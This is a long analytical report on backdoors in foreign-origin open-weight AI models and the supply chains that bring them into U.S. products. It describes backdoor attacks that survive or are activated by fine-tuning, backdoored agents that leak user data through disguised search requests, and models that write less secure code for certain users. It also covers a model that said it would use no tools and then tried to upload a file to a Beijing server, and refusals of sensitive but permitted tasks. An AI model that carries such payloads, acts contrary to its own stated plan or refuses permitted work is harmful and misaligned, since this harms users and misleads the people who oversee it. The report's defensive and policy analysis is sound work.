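An integrator normally fine-tunes for its own purposes and doesn't know that there is anything to remove. Whether the backdoor survives depends on how the new task and the backdoor interact in the weights. Let L_task be the loss on the integrator's examples and L_backdoor the loss on the attacker's. One small training step with learning rate η changes the weights by −η ∇L_task, and so changes the backdoor's loss by approximately

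−η (∇L_task · ∇L_backdoor).

If the gradients of the integrator's training loss and the backdoor's loss point in opposing directions, a training step raises the backdoor's loss and weakens the backdoor. If the gradients are perpendicular, the step does not change the backdoor. If they point in similar directions, the step strengthens it.

Kurita and colleagues used this relation in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020). They penalised conflict between the two gradients while planting the backdoor, so that later fine-tuning would damage it less. They tested the attack on sentiment, toxicity and spam classifiers, and a keyword could still change the answer after fine-tuning. Some earlier attacks had assumed that the user would leave part of the model unchanged.

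Newer attacks extend the idea to language models that users fine-tune several times. Huang and colleagues describe work in 2026 that aligns the attacker's gradients with those of clean tasks so that the backdoor survives several rounds. Testing has also become more realistic. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) uses successive training rounds that the attacker can't control or predict, first on clean data for the task used to plant the backdoor and then on programming and mathematics problems.

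An attacker can also choose a trigger that has little to do with the integrator's task. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes a base model with a secret instruction that makes fine-tuned versions reveal the user's fine-tuning data. Training for one to ten passes through that data did not weaken the backdoor. With more passes, the extracted text matched the data more closely because the model had memorised more of it. The paper attributes the backdoor's survival to the large difference between the secret instruction and the instructions in the user's data.

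In 115 experiments on agents, Huang and colleagues planted one backdoor, then trained the model on a second of their own design to measure whether the first survived. The second round erased the first backdoor about 56% of the time. Among the rest, 15 backdoors stayed intact, 10 weakened, and in 19 cases the first trigger set off the second payload. (These counts total 38% of the experiments rather than 44%, so the 56% figure may have a different base.) When the first model contained two to four backdoors, the second round erased only about 36% of them.

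The 56% figure does not predict the effect of ordinary customisation. Planting a second backdoor, which could be a first step in deliberately removing an unknown one, teaches the model another conditional rule. Fine-tuning on customer-service transcripts, for example, might erase fewer backdoors because it may never change the part of the model that recognises the trigger.

In some attacks, fine-tuning is the trigger. Gloaguen, Vero, Staab and Vechev developed one in *Watch your steps* (2025), published in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The attacker simulates a user's fine-tuning while preparing the model and adjusts the weights so that the payload appears only after fine-tuning. An integrator who tests the downloaded model thoroughly, finds nothing and then fine-tunes it on harmless data would activate the payload. They would have to test the model again after fine-tuning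 to have any chance of noticing.

### Agents that leak data or run commands

Zhang and Pei used their topic triggers to make agents leak stored information about their users. When a question contains the trigger words, the agent looks up details such as the user's name, location and contact information, then sends them to the attacker inside what looks like an ordinary search request. The user still gets a helpful answer. On a standard test of conversation quality, the backdoored models scored less than 1% below the originals.

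The success rates of 94% and above are the share of cases in which the agent looked up the details and then sent a request to the attacker's server. Zhang and Pei ran the agents in an isolated environment with invented users. The attack works only if the agent stores sensitive information and can contact arbitrary outside servers, so a deployer can block it by restricting either.

The attacker's server can also send back text that steers the conversation towards further personal details. In Zhang and Pei's tests, two filtering products let through 81% to 87% of this text, compared with 27% to 40% when it contained an explicit request for the information. The filters check only the returned text, so they miss the stolen data, which leaves in the outgoing request.

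The amount an attacker could collect over a longer conversation is less certain. Zhang and Pei estimate that an attacker would obtain about 7.8 of 10 profile fields in five turns if the user always cooperated. The estimate falls to 0.8 if there is only a 25% chance at each turn that the user stays engaged and the trigger remains active. They calculated both figures from single-turn results, without observing real conversations.

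*Malice in Agentland* (2026) reports a similar payload delivered by a different route. Poisoning a small number of the demonstrations used to train an agent made it leak confidential user information more than 80% of the time. Four guardrail models, which are separate models that screen an agent's behaviour, and one defence that examines the weights all failed to stop the attack.

A backdoor in a speech recognition model can cause an agent built on an untampered language model to carry out an attacker's instructions. Krčo and colleagues trained a speech recognition model to add an instruction to transfer $5,000 whenever a particular person spoke. The model inserted malicious instructions into 96.9% of that person's transcripts. They then gave the transcripts to agents built on untampered versions of GPT-4o and Claude in a simulated bank. The agents made the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases,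 because they received the added sentence as part of the user's request. An integrator who examined only the language model would not find the backdoor.

Coding agents are an attractive target because they routinely run commands on a developer's computer. *Trained to betray*, by Microsoft researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), reports that poisoned datasets and model files can lead such agents to run an attacker's code. In the Lazarus example, the agent downloads the attacker's program during a routine task and runs it with the agent's existing permissions.

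Microsoft says it has not seen anyone use Lazarus in a real attack. Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at Exabeam, said in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that companies should prepare for such backdoors but that the "sleeper agent" framing "gets ahead of the evidence". However, poisoning a model is already cheap. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) describes a security researcher who poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. The attacker would still have to persuade someone to download the poisoned model, or get into a system that already stores a trusted one.

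## How do foreign-origin models reach U.S. developers and products?

A foreign-origin model can end up in a U.S. product without any contract or payment between its developer and the company selling the product. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them, change them and pass them on. Each handover is another chance to alter the weights, and the recipient often knows less about where they came from.

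In April 2026, the U.S. House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China began investigating how American companies use Chinese models. They first wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026). In July they extended the investigation with a letter to the delivery company DoorDash (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks*, 2026). The committees published their joint report on 20 November.

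Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash said its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers and that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families. It counted a family as deployed if running it had cost at least $5,000, so all 25 together may have cost as little as $125,000 to run. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing. Anysphere built its main coding model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

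The committees called these cases "illustrative, not exhaustive", as Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) notes. The three companies were hand-picked, so they can show how the models reach U.S. companies but can't be used to estimate how many others use them.

### Why companies choose these models

*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that all three companies said they choose models on performance, cost, speed and flexibility, and that Chinese open-weight models compete on all four. The committees found that a U.S. model can cost up to 30 times as much per token as a Chinese one when a company pays for access over the internet. They did not estimate the cost of running a model on a company's own hardware. The best American open-weight model came tenth in the latest independent performance ranking they reviewed, behind six Chinese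 models.

Airbnb told the committees that proprietary models offered "limited flexibility". With open weights, a company can fine-tune a model on its own data and decide where it runs. It can also keep using a downloaded version even if the developer changes its prices or terms.

A company that runs a model's weights on a U.S. server, rather than using the model on the developer's servers, also gains some security. The developer no longer receives every prompt, and the model stays the same until the company changes it. The committees accepted that U.S. hosting substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China.

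A backdoor is part of the weights, however, so it moves to the new server with them. If the model runs an agent with internet access, the backdoor could send data out again, as in Zhang and Pei's experiments. Cisco advises companies that who hosts a model and what its weights have inherited are separate questions, and that evidence on one does not answer the other.

People who have followed the investigation disagree about how careful companies are. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, says companies will ignore security "in pursuit of a lower front end cost". Uren finds the companies' answers reassuring. DoorDash, for example, said it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. That precaution would limit the damage from many payloads, even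 if nobody found the backdoor. But DoorDash was describing its own practice to a committee that was investigating it.

### Downloading from a hub

The most direct route is to download the developer's own files from a model hub. The largest hub, Hugging Face, had more than 18 million users and at least 3 million models in September 2026, according to Nvidia, as reported in UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia’s $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*.

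The original developer can plant a backdoor before publishing a model. Later, an attacker could take over the developer's account or break into the hub and alter the files, leaving a changed model under a name that users trust. An impostor could also publish a changed copy under a similar name.

Developers who download a model directly can examine more of it than those who receive it by any other route. They have the publisher's name, a description of the model and the complete weights, so they can run any available test for as long as they like. They usually can't see the training data or how the model was trained.

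Nvidia, the American chip company, announced in September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion, and it expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. In a competition inquiry, the U.S. Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a "fundamental distribution point for AI", according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The purchase would also put the main hub under a company that publishes its own models, including some that it built on Chinese weights.

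### Renting a hosted copy from a U.S. company

Large models need expensive hardware, so many companies pay a cloud provider to run them. The provider downloads the weights, installs them on its own servers and sells access by the token. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, for example, added models from DeepSeek and Alibaba in 2025.

The provider could also alter the weights, perhaps for an innocent reason such as compressing them to serve more customers on the same chips. The customer sees the model's name and its answers, but often not the weights. Without the weights, the customer can't use weight analysis, which looks for statistical signs of a backdoor, and has to trust that the provider is running the version it advertises. A routing service, which forwards each request to one of many models, adds another party between the customer and the model.

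### Modified copies and adapters

Many people download a copy of a model that someone else has changed. The republisher may have fine-tuned the model, merged it with another by combining their weights, or compressed it by storing each weight less precisely so that it runs on a cheaper computer. Anyone who published a version could have added a backdoor. The next user sees the last publisher's name and whatever that publisher wrote about which models the copy was built from.

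*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) traced one part of this supply, altered copies that refuse fewer requests than the original models. Of the models it identified, 57% came from Western base models and 38% from Chinese ones, and Qwen accounted for 80% of the Chinese group. Two accounts that republish other people's models in bulk, mradermacher and Triangle104, handled both Chinese and Western models, so a company that avoided Chinese models could still end up using copies from these accounts.

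These shares may differ for other kinds of copies, since people who want a model without refusals may choose different base models than people who want one for accounting.

An adapter separates the change from the base model. Suppose W is one of the base model's weight matrices. A LoRA adapter stores two thin matrices, B and A, and the combined model uses

W′ = W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 adapter (B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows) stores 131,072 numbers for that matrix, or 0.8% as many. The adapter's publisher could hide a backdoor in BA without changing W, so an inspector who examined only the base model would miss it.

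Adapters make it easier for an inspector to identify the base model, because an adapter normally works only with the model it was made for and its user has to know which one that is. That information can be lost if someone adds BA to W and publishes the result, W′, as a new model. An inspector can then recover the change by subtracting W from W′, but only if they suspect the right base.

### Cursor's Composer 2

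Anysphere launched Composer 2, a model that writes and edits software, in March 2026. The announcement did not mention Moonshot. A developer called Fynn then noticed an identifier in responses from Cursor's servers that referred to Kimi K2.5, one of Moonshot's open-weight models, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. Anysphere's co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged the omission and promised to be clearer about the origin of future models.

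Moonshot confirmed the connection in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on 20 March. Moonshot said Cursor had access to Kimi through the model-hosting company Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, a post on Cursor's website, Rush also names Kimi K2.5 as the base.

The model therefore passed through several hands:

1. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 and published the weights. It could have planted a backdoor at any point in training, and Anysphere could examine the published weights but not how Moonshot had produced them.
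2. Fireworks hosted the model and provided the platform for reinforcement learning, so it could in principle have altered what Anysphere received.
3. Anysphere trained the model further in two phases, which it describes in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). It continued pretraining to improve the model's knowledge and coding ability, then used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve how it completes programming tasks. Anysphere could also have added a backdoor, and so could anyone who poisoned its training data.
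4. A programmer using Cursor saw the name Composer 2 and the code it wrote. Without Fynn's discovery, that programmer would have had little reason to look into Kimi.

This reconstruction shows who had the opportunity to plant a backdoor. It is not evidence that any of them did.

Anysphere has stressed how much training it added. Lee Robinson, a vice president at the company, said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base. For the later Composer 2.5, which starts from the same version of Kimi, the company puts its own share at 85%. If the base took the same amount of computing in both calculations, Anysphere's own training grew from about 3 times that amount to about 5.7 times.

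Neither figure measures how much of Kimi's behaviour remains. Anysphere's training was far more extensive than the fine-tuning in most experiments on backdoor survival, so those experiments don't settle whether a backdoor in Kimi would have survived.

The House report brought the case back into the news in November, after SpaceX had completed its purchase of Cursor in August. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor told the committees it planned to "explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. Cursor is also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI business. The same week, officials were discussing whether to make U.S. companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*.

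### Chinese weights under an American name

A stray identifier revealed Composer 2's origin, whereas NVIDIA openly documents which of its Nemotron language models it built on other companies' weights. Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) used this documentation in *Models don't have passports* to test whether a model's ancestry is still detectable after another company has retrained and renamed it. They work at Cisco, which sells AI security products, and at the start-up VAIL.

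In the larger of two samples, 27 of 46 Nemotron models used Qwen weights, 10 used NVIDIA's own and 9 used weights from Meta's Llama. More than half of this sample therefore counts as foreign-origin under the definition used here, although NVIDIA, an American company, published every model. Another Nemotron model, from the smaller sample, descends from a DeepSeek model based on Qwen, so two Chinese companies had trained its weights before NVIDIA retrained it.

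The team used two kinds of fingerprint. Cisco's tool compares statistical features of the weights. VAIL's method gives each model the same fixed inputs and derives a fingerprint from the scores it assigns to possible outputs. For each Nemotron model, the researchers listed the most similar models in a catalogue (15 out of 184 for Cisco, 100 out of 1,159 for VAIL) and counted how many were Qwen models. They then calculated

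enrichment = Qwen's share of the most similar models ÷ Qwen's share of the catalogue.

An enrichment of 1 means that Qwen models appear as often as they would by chance. For Nemotron models built on Qwen weights, the enrichment was 1.74 with Cisco's tool and 1.89 with VAIL's. These are the underlying shares:

| Weights the Nemotron model started from | Qwen share, Cisco: average (range) | Qwen share, VAIL: average (range) |
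|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% (7–33%) | 28.1% (0–54%) |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% (7–33%) | 20.4% (1–38%) |
| Llama | 0.0% (0–0%) | 3.9% (0–18%) |
| Expected by chance | 12.0% | 14.9% |

With both methods, the averages follow the documented ancestry. When the team shuffled the ancestry labels 100,000 times, almost none of the shuffles produced an ordering this clear. Qwen's popularity doesn't explain the result either, because Google's and Meta's models had no more Qwen models near them than expected by chance.

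The ranges show that this test can reveal little about a single model. With Cisco's tool, the number of Qwen models among the 15 nearest ranged from one to five, both for models built on Qwen weights and for models built on NVIDIA's own weights. In VAIL's catalogue, at least one Qwen-based model had no Qwen models among its 100 nearest. Chang and colleagues therefore treat a match as a reason to investigate, and they require documentation or direct verification before they call one model the parent of another.

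NVIDIA's own models resembled Qwen more than chance would predict under VAIL's method, but not under Cisco's tool. This may be because NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which could make a model behave like Qwen without inheriting any of its weights. Chang and colleagues could not rule out other explanations, such as differences between the two catalogues.

Cisco's tool does better when an investigator already suspects a particular parent model and compares the two models directly. In a test on 111 pairs of models, it classified 107 correctly and recognised every ordinary fine-tuned or compressed copy, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). The four errors involved drastic changes, such as shrinking a model from 12 layers to 4.

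A direct comparison would probably have worked for Composer 2, but only for someone who had its weights. VAIL's method needs the model's output scores, which a coding tool doesn't normally show its users. An investigator who confirmed a link to a parent model would know which other models to examine if somebody found a backdoor, but would still not know whether the parent contains one.

### Face models inside software libraries

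Some software libraries supply models automatically, so a developer who installs the library never chooses one. For example, the Python package for InsightFace, an open-source toolkit for face analysis, by default downloads a set of pretrained models the first time a program needs them. The set includes a face detector, models that locate landmarks such as the eyes, and an embedding model.

That one download can supply most of the chain of models that Le Roux and colleagues attacked. The toolkit's maintainers, or anyone who gained control of the files that the package fetches, could alter any of the models. A company that integrates the library can find the model files on its disk and test them. But its list of software components may give only the library's name and version, which would not reveal a change to the models.

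InsightFace publishes its code under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, but it offers the pretrained models for non-commercial research only. A business needs a separate licence to use the models. One that read only the code's licence might ship the models without permission, and would then have a reason not to name them to its customers.

These models are also hard to assign to a single country. ArcFace, the toolkit's best-known method for training embedding models, came largely from researchers at Imperial College London. The datasets used to train the released models include Glint360K, from the Chinese company DeepGlint, and WebFace, which researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing helped assemble. Other datasets derive from MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrity photos that Microsoft withdrew in 2019.

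Datasets of this size are a potential target for poisoning. Le Roux and colleagues found that poisoning 0.05% of the training images was enough to plant a hidden trigger in one architecture. In Glint360K, which has about 17 million images, that would be about 8,500. Their training data differed, so this number only indicates the scale. Someone who helps assemble the dataset could easily add that many images, but an outsider would have to get them past the cleaning that removes wrongly labelled faces.

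The buyer of a finished camera or door-entry system is less able than a Cursor user to find out where the model came from. The system opens a door or reports a name, and it may never show the embedding that produced the match. The buyer would have to ask the seller, who may have bought the recognition software from someone else.

### How much use there is

Public measures of adoption count different things. The House committees cited downloads from the leading hub. Uren reported data from OpenRouter, an American routing service. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted the models that scientists name in their papers.

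| Measure | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Hub downloads over about a year to November 2026 (Bot Mutiny) | 41% were of Chinese models | Files fetched, whether or not anyone used them |
| American requests through OpenRouter, August 2026 (Uren) | 60% of tokens went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese | Traffic on one routing service |
| Uncensored copies (*Uncensored Open-weight Models*) | 38% had a Chinese base | Published models of one kind, whether or not anyone used them |
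| Scientific papers that use one model family (*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*) | 60.5% of open-weight uses were Chinese | Researchers' choices, not commercial products |

The last figure is a share of open-weight uses, not of all the papers. Qwen appeared in 22.0% of the papers and made up 49.9% of the open-weight uses, which implies that about 44% of the papers used an open-weight model. The Chinese share of all the papers was therefore about 27%, less than half the headline figure. The OpenRouter figure also depends on what it is a share of. If "most" refers to the requests, Chinese models received between 30% and 60% of American traffic on that service.

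In their April letter to Anysphere, the committees made a much broader claim, putting the Chinese share of global AI workloads at about 1% in late 2024 and 30% at the end of 2025. The chairmen qualified both figures with "reportedly". These figures are the hardest to interpret because "workload" has no standard definition.

Qwen is the leading model family on several of the measures. It had the largest group of related models on Hugging Face in March 2026, according to *Two Loops* (2026) by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. It also leads among uncensored copies of Chinese models and in scientific papers.

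None of these figures counts facial recognition models separately, and all of them miss most private use. A company that downloads Qwen once and runs it for millions of customers adds one download to the hub's count and nothing to OpenRouter's. If the company also renames the model, its customers cannot connect the product with Alibaba unless the company tells them or someone like Fynn notices.

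## Has a planted trigger been found in a model in real use?

The best-known investigations of Chinese AI models have not confirmed any harmful backdoor deliberately planted in the weights. They found language models that wrote worse code for some users, refused some kinds of work and, in one case, tried to contact a server in Beijing, but they did not show that anyone intended this. They tested only a handful of language models and no facial recognition models.

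Planted triggers exist in models that anyone can download, but the known ones are demonstrations. Gaperon-8B's developers openly added theirs, the Latin phrase that switches the model to French. In July 2023 the French start-up Mithril Security presented PoisonGPT. The company took GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, and changed one stored fact with ROME, a method that edits a single weight matrix. The altered model answered that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. On ToxiGen, a test of how well models recognise toxic language, its accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1%. Mithril then uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", leaving out the "h" in EleutherAI.

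PoisonGPT showed that an impostor could put an altered model on a real hub under a plausible name. But Mithril chose an absurd payload and announced what it had done, so the episode isn't evidence that anyone has attacked users this way. The malicious files that security companies have found on hubs aren't evidence of it either, because they carry ordinary malware.

### Do Chinese models write worse code for Americans?

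The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton tested this in May 2026. For *What's in America's Code?* (2026), its staff ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. The models wrote new programs, added features to existing ones and looked for ten security flaws that the team had hidden in a small application. In total, the models produced about 460,000 lines of code.

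The team kept the task the same and changed who appeared to be asking. In the simplest version, it told the model in one line that the code was for a U.S. federal agency, a Hong Kong democracy group or a local football fan club, among others. In longer versions, it gave the model a persona, such as a senior engineer at a major U.S. defence contractor or at a Chinese company.

When the user was identified as a U.S. government agency rather than left unspecified, the vulnerability score of Qwen3-Coder's code rose by 130%. The scores of MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro also rose, one by 20% and the other by 5%, while Claude's fell by 18%. The score of Kimi K2.5, the base of Cursor's Composer 2, did not change. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* points out that Kimi K2.5 also had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five, below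 that of Claude, the American model. A buyer who rejected all the Chinese models would therefore have excluded the one that wrote the safest code.

Booz Allen says it did not see the models insert backdoors into code and has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally. It still recommends that the government ban the Chinese models it tested. The firm sells AI evaluation services and does technology work for the government, so it could gain from a ban.

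The 130% figure is less well supported than the total number of trials suggests. The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* counts 3,389 runs, but the team scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities and attributes the gap to refusals. An even split across five models and 27 descriptions of the user would give seven or eight scored programs per combination, before any division by task or language. The team repeated key tests up to 15 times, so the 130% figure may rest on more programs than that. The appendix gives no confidence interval for it.

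The refusals themselves are easier to interpret. Chinese models turned down between 8% and 80% of mock U.S. government tasks on subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, compared with 2% for Claude. The team wrote matching versions about Russia for many of the tasks, and Booz Allen reports that the Chinese models complied with those. (The appendix also claims that they refused the China version "in all cases", which is hard to square with a refusal rate of 8%.)

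An earlier study found a similar effect with political cues. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), from the security company CrowdStrike, describes tests on the downloadable weights of DeepSeek-R1, which rules out interference from filters in DeepSeek's app. CrowdStrike combined 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of the user and sent each combination five times, for 30,250 responses per model. Another language model graded the code, and it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy in a sample of 85 responses that a person had also graded.

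DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time without a description of the user, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. With 250 responses for each description, that means 68 vulnerable programs instead of about 48. If the responses were independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time. Comparing 120 descriptions with the baseline would therefore produce three or four such gaps even if none of the descriptions mattered. The broader pattern is more convincing, because CrowdStrike found statistically significant declines in security for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement that China has banned.

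The October 2026 reports about Qwen3-Coder and a U.S. defence contractor concern a third study, by the Israeli start-up Hirundo. According to a Russian-language news report, *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026), Hirundo found vulnerabilities in 70% of the applications that the model wrote for an American defence contractor and 59% of those it wrote for a Chinese one. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code When Told It’s for US*, gives the increase as 19%, which is the relative increase from 59% to 70%. This figure measures a change in the share of applications with vulnerabilities, so it can't be compared with Booz Allen's 130%, which measures a change in a vulnerability score.

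The Russian report doesn't give the number of applications. Hirundo would have needed about 145 in each group for an 11-point gap to be statistically significant by the usual test. The gap disappeared after Hirundo modified the model. Hirundo has a stake in that result because, according to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*, it planned to publish a "Westernized" version of Qwen.

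### Does different behaviour mean that someone planted it?

All three studies report behaviour that depends on who the user seems to be, and a backdoor would also produce that. But the effects are much weaker than those of the backdoors that researchers build. Suppose a share b of the model's programs is vulnerable anyway, and the cue spoils a share s of the programs that would otherwise have been safe. The vulnerable share with the cue present is then

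b + (1 − b) × s.

For Hirundo's figures, with the Chinese contractor as the baseline, s is 11/41, or about 27%. For CrowdStrike's Tibet example, it is 8.2/81, or about 10%. The triggers that Zhang and Pei planted worked more than 94% of the time. A weak effect doesn't exclude a backdoor, because an attacker might deliberately choose a low rate to make the flaws look like ordinary mistakes. But when the effect is weak, several innocent explanations could account for the same numbers.

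One is censorship training. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and developers train their models to comply. In one of Booz Allen's tests, MiniMax M2.5's written reasoning cited a rule against military assistance, but the model still wrote the air-defence code, with more flaws than usual and six imports of software packages that don't exist. It seems to have handled a conflict between two instructions badly. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests from Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a full answer. CrowdStrike had removed any outside filter, so the refusals must come from the weights. They are deliberate and conditional, but their purpose is censorship and the user can see them.

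Censorship training could also affect code without anyone planning it. CrowdStrike suggests that DeepSeek's model learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad and then behaved badly in general when they appeared, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. It thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure programs. CrowdStrike found the same bias, often stronger, in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. Training on such answers could easily pass on a broad association, but probably not a rule tied to one rare phrase, unless the phrase appeared in the training material.

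Chance is a bigger problem when the payload is insecure code than with most other payloads, because language models often write insecure code without a trigger. The security company Veracode tested 18 models in 2026 and found vulnerabilities in 38% of their output, according to TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*. Even the two best models failed 27% of the tests. One insecure program for an American customer is therefore not evidence of a trigger, and testers need many repetitions to show that a small difference between two groups of programs isn't due to chance.

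Differences between Booz Allen's personas could also come from how well the model knows U.S. and Chinese security standards. The American persona works on classified systems and has to meet named U.S. standards, the Chinese persona has to meet Chinese standards, and the neutral persona's prompt doesn't mention security. The 130% result avoids this problem because it comes from the one-line description, but a model may also write a longer, more elaborate program for a government agency, with more places for mistakes.

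Investigators could separate these explanations with further tests:

| Test | Planted for American users | Censorship training or a learned association | Chance or wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat many times on new tasks | Gap remains | Gap remains | A chance gap disappears |
| Reword the description and change only the country | Gap follows the American identity | Gap follows politically sensitive subjects | A gap caused by wording disappears |
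| Sort the flaws by type | Flaws an attacker could use keep recurring | General carelessness, including code that doesn't run | Same mix as for other users |
| Inspect the developer's training data | Insecure code paired with American users | Refusals and political answers | Nothing relevant |

CrowdStrike's results fit the third column best. The cues were subjects that China censors, and in the example CrowdStrike published, the code for a Tibetan bank wasn't valid PHP, the language the task required. A saboteur would want the program to run, so invalid code is weak evidence of sabotage. The Booz Allen and Hirundo results are harder to classify because the cue was an American government or defence customer, which might be an attacker's target, a sensitive subject for the model, or both.

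Removing the behaviour doesn't show where it came from either. Nous Research, an American AI laboratory, retrained Qwen3.8-27B on about 52.8 million tokens and cut the share of answers containing propaganda from 22% to 1%, according to Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba’s AI to say things China usually censors*. The laboratory concluded that Alibaba had applied the political layer late and thinly. Hirundo's modification also removed the coding gap. But retraining can erase a backdoor as well as a learned association, so the gap could have come from either. A more informative experiment would retrain the model only on political answers, without any code, and then measure the coding gap again. A smaller gap would favour a learned association.

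### The upload to Beijing

The incident that looked most like a payload in action came in October 2026. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools, but then listed what was on the machine and tried to upload a test file to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing, according to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026). The upload failed because Cohere's test environment had no internet connection.

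In a test, an Alibaba model tried to reach a Beijing server in fewer than one in 100,000 of its actions. Cohere calculated that a service with 10 million agent actions a week could still see up to 100 attempts, according to The Standard's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*. Cohere competes with free Chinese models and sells its own to governments, but it did not claim to have found a backdoor. It said the behaviour could be a deliberate "call home" mechanism or a harmless remnant of training, and that nobody outside Alibaba could tell which.

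Outside researchers favoured the second explanation. According to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*, Alibaba probably trained the model in thousands of practice environments, and if those routinely saved files to Alibaba's servers, the model would have learned to do the same. Critics also objected to how Cohere looked for the cause. It gave the model the start of a network command and let it fill in the address, which can lead a model to produce addresses it saw in training. But the first upload attempt happened without that prompting.

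Cohere published its raw records. UA.News' *Cohere says Qwen tried to contact a server in China* reports that one sceptic who went through them accepted that Qwen invents suspicious web addresses but found no confirmation of a backdoor. No trigger has been identified. The case for a planted rule would be far stronger if someone found a feature of the input that raised the rate from one in 100,000 to nearly 100%. Even then, investigators would have to check that the feature didn't merely resemble one of the practice environments.

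### What Congress and U.S. agencies have alleged

Finding 5 of the joint House report of November 2026 is the most relevant to hidden triggers. It states that the risks of Chinese models are growing as the models become more capable, and that their behaviour and security properties "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect." The first claim concerns what users can do with a capable model, which doesn't require a backdoor. In their foreword, the chairmen cite a model from the Chinese company Zhipu that can build complete cyberattacks, and breaches of South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

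The second half of the finding could refer equally to a backdoor or to the unexplained coding differences. It describes a limit of testing and is not a claim that a Chinese developer planted anything. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee also received classified briefings and attached a classified annex, so the public can't know everything they were told.

The chairmen also cite a September 2026 advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which concerns the copying of American models rather than backdoors. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other companies of collecting billions of tokens of output from models such as Claude and GPT and training their own models on it, a technique called distillation. The alleged victims are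 the American developers, not the people who download Chinese models.

In the advisory, the agencies advise U.S. companies to "subtly alter responses" to accounts they suspect of copying. This bears on the coding studies because it suggests another way for strange behaviour to arise without a backdoor. If a Chinese developer trained on the altered answers, its model could acquire faults that nobody at that developer had chosen.

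The U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, has also compared Chinese and American models. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that testers had placed in the material they were working on. Any attacker can exploit this weakness with an ordinary sentence, so it points to poor defences rather than a secret trigger.

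### How real is the threat?

One of the sceptics' two main arguments comes from Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology. According to Semafor, Sacks argues that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server a model runs on, not on who made the model. That addresses concerns about sending data to China, but not about a backdoor in the weights.

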